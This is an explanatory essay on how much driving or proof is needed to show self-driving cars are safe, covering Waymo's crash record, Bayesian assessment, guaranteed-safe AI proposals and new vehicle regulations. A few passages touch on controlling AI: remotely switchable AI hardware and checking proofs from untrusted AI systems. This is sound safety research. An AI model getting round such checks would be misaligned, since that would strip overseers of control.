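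Suppose each mile carries the same small probability r of a death, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

This equals 5% when rn = ln 20, or about 3. A fleet that drives 3/r miles without a death has therefore shown, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is below r. The 95% means that a fleet with a death rate of r or more would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. The probability that the fleet is safe enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the fleet was to be safe enough before the test.

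*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this formula to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. A test fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph. If one person died during the test, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion.

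The table gives their results for this and two more demanding goals, all at 95% confidence.

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
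| Have an 80% chance of showing an improvement, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet needs 215 billion miles if the cars reduce deaths by 5%. With an 80% reduction, it would need only about 580 million miles, even if the test allowed up to two deaths.

One participant on a mailing list for safety engineers called it "silly" of Kalra and Paddock to assume a fleet of 100 cars, which would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. A hundred thousand cars, each driving an hour a day, could do it in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to decide whether to allow mass operation at all. Regulators can tell from past accidents that most large airliners have been safe, but they have to judge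 a new type before it carries passengers. If 100,000 cars have to drive for years to produce the evidence, the public bears the risk in the meantime.

### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades earlier. Critical systems on airliners usually had to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. By the formula above, showing that a system meets it would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of testing without a failure.

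Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer who began with no opinion about the failure rate should conclude from a clean test. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million.

Testing reveals the most frequent faults first, so fixing every fault it reveals does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini compared one military-style command and control program after 40 failures and after 130. Between those points, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

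Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could fill the gap left by testing. If a company's design method has succeeded in all of its first n projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the next project's chance of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Running several independently written programs and comparing their outputs helps less than it seems, because different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Proofs depend on the accuracy of their world models. They concluded that combining all this evidence would justify somewhat stronger claims, but not claims of one failure in a billion hours.

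Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA shared this concern in their 1993 paper, *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and still considered its basic message valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulator and the program that judged each result were correct. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, although some later papers had assumed they did. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can collect.

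Cars have an easier safety target than airliners. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, the American traffic death rate in 2013 was one per 3.7 million hours of driving, about 270 times the rate in the aviation requirement. A large robotaxi fleet can drive far enough to test whether its death rate is that low.

### Waymo's record

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets. Waymo's next update, which runs to the end of June, covers 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and reports a 95% reduction.

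| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 |

Luck cannot explain these differences. If human drivers would have had 58 serious crashes, the chance of three or fewer is less than one in 10²⁰. Even if Waymo's benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the chance would be only about one in a billion. It is less certain whether the comparison is fair.

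Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for all injuries, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. It doesn't adjust the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way, which probably favours the human drivers.

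Comparisons of crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or vehicles involved in crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo compares its cars with the second rate because it counts every crash involving one of its cars as a full crash.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including a 2025 study that compared crash rates by type over 56.7 million miles. In the latest data, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% below the benchmark, while rear-end injury crashes were 48% below it. A car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind at a red light. Of the 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County reported so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times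 article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to the benchmark because the average human driver may be distracted or have an old car. They argue that the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo's best answer is that, across 25 million miles, its cars had 86% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This accounts for the age of the cars but not for distracted or drunk drivers. Waymo says it can't exclude those drivers from its crash benchmark because nobody records how many miles they drive.

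Empty cars also make the reduction in injuries harder to interpret, because they carry nobody who could get hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now have no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That could account for some of the reduction, but crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

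The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which of the remaining crashes a person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

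The institute could not do the same for any other company, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its record therefore supports a strong claim about its own cars on certain streets, but not about self-driving cars in general.

### Why deaths are harder to assess

On the streets where Waymo drives, human drivers have about 21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per 100 million miles. That is about 20 times the 2013 national death rate, so evidence about serious injuries builds up much faster than evidence about deaths.

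At the 2013 fatality rate, we would expect about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles, and the chance of seeing none would be 9%. Over 271.3 million miles, that chance falls to 5.2%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

However, people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes, none of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. One of them, in San Francisco, killed one person and involved an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in Arizona in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. In August 2026, a pedestrian died in a crash in Dallas, but Waymo's latest figures don't cover that area or period.

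Two deaths in 271.3 million miles, compared with the three expected at the 2013 national rate, are weak evidence of improvement. A fleet with that same national rate would have two or fewer deaths over that distance 43% of the time.

The 2013 rate is also a poor benchmark. The American death rate fell between 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, and 2013, so it may well have changed again since then. The 2013 rate includes freeways and country roads, and it counts each death once even if several vehicles were involved, whereas the Waymo count includes any death in a crash that involves one of its cars. Waymo has published a benchmark for fatal crashes, but does not yet report a separate comparison for them because its cars have not driven far enough. Two deaths would be significant evidence of an improvement only if the correct benchmark were at least 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

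If the specification is that the car never causes a death, the record looks better, because the cars have apparently caused none in 271.3 million miles. By the mileage formula, this shows at 95% confidence that they cause fewer than about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. But it would be unfair to compare this limit with the rate of deaths in all crashes involving human drivers, because human drivers don't cause every fatal crash they are in.

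Simulation offers some further evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the chain of events, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results don't measure new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause.

### When the software or the road changes

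The mileage formula assumes that the same system keeps driving in the same conditions, but Waymo updates its software and combines the miles from every version. Waymo says that splitting the data by version would leave too little for a reliable comparison, and that it evaluates each new version separately before release.

Adding up the miles is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's effect so far, but it is less useful for predicting how the next version will behave. Littlewood and Strigini warned that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. They thought the only way to be confident that a fix had done no harm was to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

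How long it takes to show that a new software version is safer than human drivers depends on the kind of harm. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so a new version on the whole fleet could complete 14 million miles in about three and a half weeks. If nobody was seriously hurt, that would show at 95% confidence that its rate of serious crashes was below the human benchmark. The same test for deaths, using the 2013 death rate for human drivers, would take well over a year, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then.

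New cities have a similar effect. By March 2026, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the same distance. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result. Waymo's reductions in all injury crashes and in airbag crashes there were already statistically significant.

A driving record can cover a narrow range of conditions. Waymo's safety figures, for example, leave out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to correct how the cars dealt with construction sites. In November, after a string of incidents, California banned its driverless taxis from freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. The 271.3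 million miles on other streets could not have settled whether the cars were safe on freeways, and they include almost no driving in snow.

Rare hazards limit what a company can learn even on familiar roads. Suppose there are 100 kinds of situation that the software can't handle. Each arises once in 10 billion miles and always kills one person. Together they cause one death per 100 million miles, close to the rate for human drivers. In 271 million miles, the fleet would meet about three of them. If engineers fixed all three, 97 would remain and the death rate would fall by only 3%.

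Successive miles may not be independent either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, for an assessor who doubts independence, seeing some failures can eventually allow more confidence than seeing none. This is because a perfect record could mean that the cars keep repeating the same easy test, while occasional failures are evidence that the test is hard enough to reveal problems.

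### Using evidence from before the drive

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. Developers design, simulate and test a car before putting it on the road, and a Bayesian calculation can include evidence from that work. It starts with a probability for each possible death rate and updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate.

The difficulty is choosing the starting probabilities. If a mathematically convenient choice happens to be too optimistic, a few million clean miles will not correct it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor to justify only one statement, that the death rate is at or below an engineering goal ε with probability θ. They then assume the worst starting probabilities that are consistent with it. For a record without deaths, the worst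 case is that the rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise only just above the highest acceptable rate, p. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is acceptable is then at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Suppose the goal is for the car to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor wants to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues give the results for starting probabilities of 10% and 90%, and the same formula gives the results for other starting probabilities.

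| Probability beforehand that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong earlier evidence can therefore cut the distance to a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, while weak evidence makes it longer. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no driving at all, so the argument depends entirely on whether that confidence was justified. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in a lower rate.

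The conclusion is also sensitive to even one death. With a starting probability of 90%, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, and two deaths raise it to about 3 billion. This is because the assessor's statement allows that every car that meets the goal may be almost perfect, in which case a death would be strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. An assessor who could justify a more detailed statement would need fewer miles.

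Zhao and colleagues extended the method to new cities and software versions. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, which is just enough to support the claim there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the claim carries over without further driving. If the assessor is only 99% sure, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death in the new city. At 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original demonstration required. The same figures apply to a software update when the assessor is unsure whether it has made the car worse.

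Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from verifying a simple runtime monitor. To turn such a proof into a probability, an assessor needs to know how often similar systems with similar proofs have turned out to be unsafe. But Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false.

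## What do advocates, critics and regulators make of guaranteed safety?

Developers need an enormous amount of driving to show by testing alone that a car's worst failures are rare enough, so some researchers want them to supply proofs as well. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that the riskiest AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

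### What counts as guaranteed safe

Under their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system has a world model, a specification and a verifier that meet three conditions:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, which people should ideally decide together.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.
- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

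The guarantee can be a proof or a proved bound on the probability of failure. It can also be an estimate that is certain to converge on the right answer as computing time grows, but this is much weaker because the estimate may still be wrong when the computer stops.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest levels |
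|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to allow for everything the laws of physics permit; 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: everything people might want in every situation |
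| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The simple braking proof for the car at the crossing would reach level 10, because it is only a few lines long and anyone can check it, but its specification is at level 3.

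Its world model is harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers write by hand, including some for self-driving cars, at level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because the braking proof assumes a minimum braking rate. That assumption doesn't follow from the laws of physics and is false on a wet road.

For driving, they suggest a ranked list of rules as the specification, so that avoiding a pedestrian could take priority over staying in lane. The world model would be a set of scenarios, with models of the car, other road users and the weather. Runtime monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held. If not, a backup system would take over and maintain a smaller set of core safety rules under weaker assumptions. The backup is essential because switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous.

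### Models that err on the side of caution

Nobody has a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing actions each person might take, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to prove safety for every action listed.

The more behaviours a model treats as possible, the fewer plans count as safe. The robot in the station concourse froze because its model assumed that anyone might walk in any direction. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety keeps cars moving by assuming that people behave reasonably, but people can act in ways that this assumption excludes.

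The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model itself. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for an hour's driving is only about 96.5%. To match the 2013 American rate of one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, ε would have to be about 7.5 × 10⁻¹².

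Confirming such a small ε only by watching for model errors would take about 11 million hours of driving without an error. At 25 mph, that is about 275 million miles, the same distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no proof.

A proof therefore reduces the test driving needed only if engineers can establish the model's accuracy with less driving than they would need without the proof. They might test the model's parts separately. For example, if a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But thick fog affects both sensors, so engineers also need evidence that the failures are independent.

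Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty, as in the formula above. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so good models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

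The second reply doesn't help with driving, where a car's bad predictions can kill someone. The third is fair, although a driving record can reveal dangers that nobody thought to include in a model.

### Systems built to be proved safe

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that engineers should design systems whose safety can be proved. This approach avoids the obstacle of Rice's theorem, which concerns arbitrary programs.

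In the approach Dalrymple and colleagues describe, engineers would start with simple sensors, motors, memory chips and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. They would then combine these parts into larger systems and build the proofs for those systems from the proofs for the parts. The proofs have to cover the hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of their chips. Where a system now uses a neural network, AI tools would write ordinary code to do the same job, or extract the algorithm the network had learned, and then verify the code.

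The case for proof is strongest when someone is trying to cause a failure. If a drone's radio software crashes on one message in a billion, testing will probably miss the flaw and ordinary users will rarely notice it, but an attacker will look for that message.

A proof also reduces the need for trust. An untrusted AI system could design a controller and prove it safe, and a checking program of a few hundred lines could confirm the proof.

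Some useful properties can be proved without a detailed model of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted area or that someone can switch off remotely. Similarly, proving that a drone stays inside a boundary would be much easier than proving that it never hits anyone, because the proof could ignore the drone's camera images. The proof would still depend on the drone's position reading being accurate, and a false satellite signal could corrupt that reading.

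### The machine in the proof and the machine in the world

Critics object that a proof applies only to symbols, and that nobody has symbolic rules accurate enough to describe a machine among people. They point out that engineers on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to rule out certain software bugs but didn't prove that the rover would land. By the critics' figures, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so most of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

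Even a perfect set of physical laws wouldn't be enough, because predictions also need initial conditions. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A complete simulation of how a virus affects someone would need the starting state of trillions of cells. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a molecule's toxicity can't be determined from physics alone, and propose inferring the missing facts from data, with cautious allowances for uncertainty.

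Defenders of the programme reply that a proof doesn't have to simulate everything. Conservation of energy, for example, limits how far a frictionless pendulum can ever swing, so nobody has to calculate each swing. Similarly, the braking proof needs only a lower limit on the car's grip, not complete data. But someone still has to establish that limit, and ice can reduce the grip below it.

The two sides also disagree about what the programme promises. Critics ridiculed the idea of proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people, but defenders said they wanted something much simpler, such as a synthesiser that makes only sequences an authority has approved. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes both versions. One example is a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Another, to which the criticism applies, is an AI system that verifies whether the risk from any given sequence is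 below a set limit.

The disagreement became more concrete after a container ship lost power in 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Defenders of guaranteed safety asked how much a provably safe design would have been worth. A sceptic answered that nobody could model the ship's power supply at the level of basic physics, and that a proof at the level of a circuit diagram would be trivial because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail.

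The reply was that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but can put accurate limits on how likely they are and how much damage they do. This is a sensible aim, and a considerable retreat from proving that an accident can't happen. The limits would also be only as accurate as the measured failure rates they depend on.

Even an accurate proof may not apply to a car on the road, because the car may differ from the one the proof describes. A factory may fit the wrong part, brake pads wear down, and a knock can turn a laser scanner by a degree. At 50 m, a one-degree error shifts an object's apparent position by almost 0.9 m, enough to make a pedestrian in the lane appear to be on the kerb. Defenders propose hardware that detects tampering, along with trustworthy records of manufacture and maintenance. A car would therefore need inspections for as long as the guarantee lasts.

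### Would anyone choose the verified system?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, raises different objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used as one of several approaches, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

He argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Results from the 2026 neural network competition support him, since the properties proved about VGG16, a far smaller image classifier, cover only tiny changes to an image. He also says that conclusions are irrelevant if they depend on treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact. That goes too far, because Murray showed that a verifier can allow for rounding in some simple networks.

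The guaranteed safe AI programme allows a verifier to check each output instead of the network itself, as a runtime monitor checks a planned trajectory. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong and why. But for a car, a proof can make that work more precise. Without the stopping-distance calculation, an engineer might not know whether an extra tenth of a second of delay matters.

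His most serious objection is that explicitly written software is unlikely to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, unverified systems will always handle some tasks. Perception is an obvious example, since no one can formally define what a pedestrian looks like.

Perception Simplex uses a simple detector only as a backup to the neural networks, so developers don't have to choose between the two. The design limits the vehicle's speed and causes some unnecessary braking. A company may be reluctant to accept these drawbacks if its rivals don't, unless a regulator or insurer insists.

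Dalrymple and colleagues expect proofs to take less work over time, because developers can reuse specifications and tools for each new system. This could matter a lot for self-driving cars. A new version of Waymo's software has to cover millions of miles before its crash record is much evidence of its safety, but rerunning a proof takes only computing time if the old world model still fits the new version.

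### What AI theorem provers change

In 2024, defenders of provable safety expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026. AI has gone well beyond that, as the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude shows. This weakens the old complaint that verification takes too much skilled labour, since AI could now make projects like the verification of the seL4 kernel far cheaper.

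The hardness theorems still apply to AI provers, because these are algorithms too. Most theorists believe that NP differs from coNP, which would mean that some safe neural networks have no short proof of safety for any prover to find. As with planning, these may not be the networks engineers care about.

A better prover might settle the vision-transformer problems that the winner of the 2026 competition left undecided. But it couldn't prove most of the properties of the traffic-sign classifiers, because the winner had already shown that they were false. Satisfying those properties would require better classifiers.

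AI can also help write world models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as readable programs, or that learning algorithms could infer a range of plausible models from data, but they warn that many learned models make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. A computer can check every step of a proof, but a model of pedestrians can only be checked against what pedestrians actually do. AI progress may therefore reduce the effort needed to produce proofs much faster than the effort needed to confirm that their assumptions are true.

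Specifications raise the same problem. If an AI system mistranslates a safety rule into logic, the proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong property. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could look for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. Suppose one requires a car to stay 1 m from everyone, and the other requires this only while the car is moving. The AI could show people the case of someone walking up to a parked car, and they could decide which rule they meant.

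### What the rules for automated vehicles require

Regulators have taken a different approach. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe in favour, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Under a United Nations notice (2026), governments have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

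The other is a global technical regulation, which has no direct force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it finds it can't.

The draft global regulation adopted in January requires a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The manufacturer must demonstrate this in a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the relevant authority may review the safety case. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service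 than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

| Rule | Status | Required level of safety | How the manufacturer shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation | Due to take effect at the end of January 2027 | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Safety case, audited safety management, monitoring |
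| UN global technical regulation | Adopted in June 2026, but needs national rules | The same | The same |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | In force | No unreasonable risk | Tests and documentation |
| US exemptions from existing vehicle standards | Available now | On one of four possible grounds, overall safety at least equal to that of vehicles without an exemption | Application to the regulator, NHTSA |
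| US performance standard for automated driving | NHTSA began work in March 2026 | Not yet set | Objective tests |

None of these rules requires a mathematical proof. The European Commission's rules are worded most like a guarantee, since they require documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. But the documentation covers "relevant scenarios", so its value depends on which scenarios the manufacturer includes.

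A proof could still be part of a safety case. A manufacturer might claim that its car always stops for stationary obstacles above a certain height, and support the claim with a proof like the one for Perception Simplex. Each assumption in the proof, such as the scanner's range in rain, would become a further claim that needs evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a safety case and accept both theoretical and empirical arguments in it, but they want it to produce a number that can be compared with the level of risk society accepts.

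The careful-driver standard is stricter than the benchmark in Waymo's safety record, because that benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is also harder to measure, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers travel. A manufacturer can show that its car reacts faster than an attentive person in a simulated emergency, but that is weak evidence of how often the car's perception fails on an ordinary street.

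American law creates a different difficulty, because NHTSA says that a federal performance standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures. A safety case depends on an assessor's judgement. A computer-checked proof would be more objective, because everyone who ran the checker would get the same answer, but someone would still have to judge whether the world model was good enough.

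The SELF DRIVE bill would require manufacturers to develop safety cases (BillTrack50, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). A U.S. House panel advanced it in February 2026, and Congress was still considering a federal framework after NHTSA's announcements at the end of July (Eno Center for Transportation, *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*). The law firm Sidley expects that the bill would lead to a federal standard very different from any before it (*Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving and may add a chapter on safety cases, but this guidance is voluntary (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

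Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft bill didn't require companies to submit their safety cases routinely to the government, Smart Cities Dive reports. Dalrymple and colleagues see outside scrutiny as one of the main benefits of a formal guarantee, because regulators and the public can challenge its assumptions. If a company doesn't share its safety case, outsiders can't check those assumptions, such as whether its model of the road includes ice.
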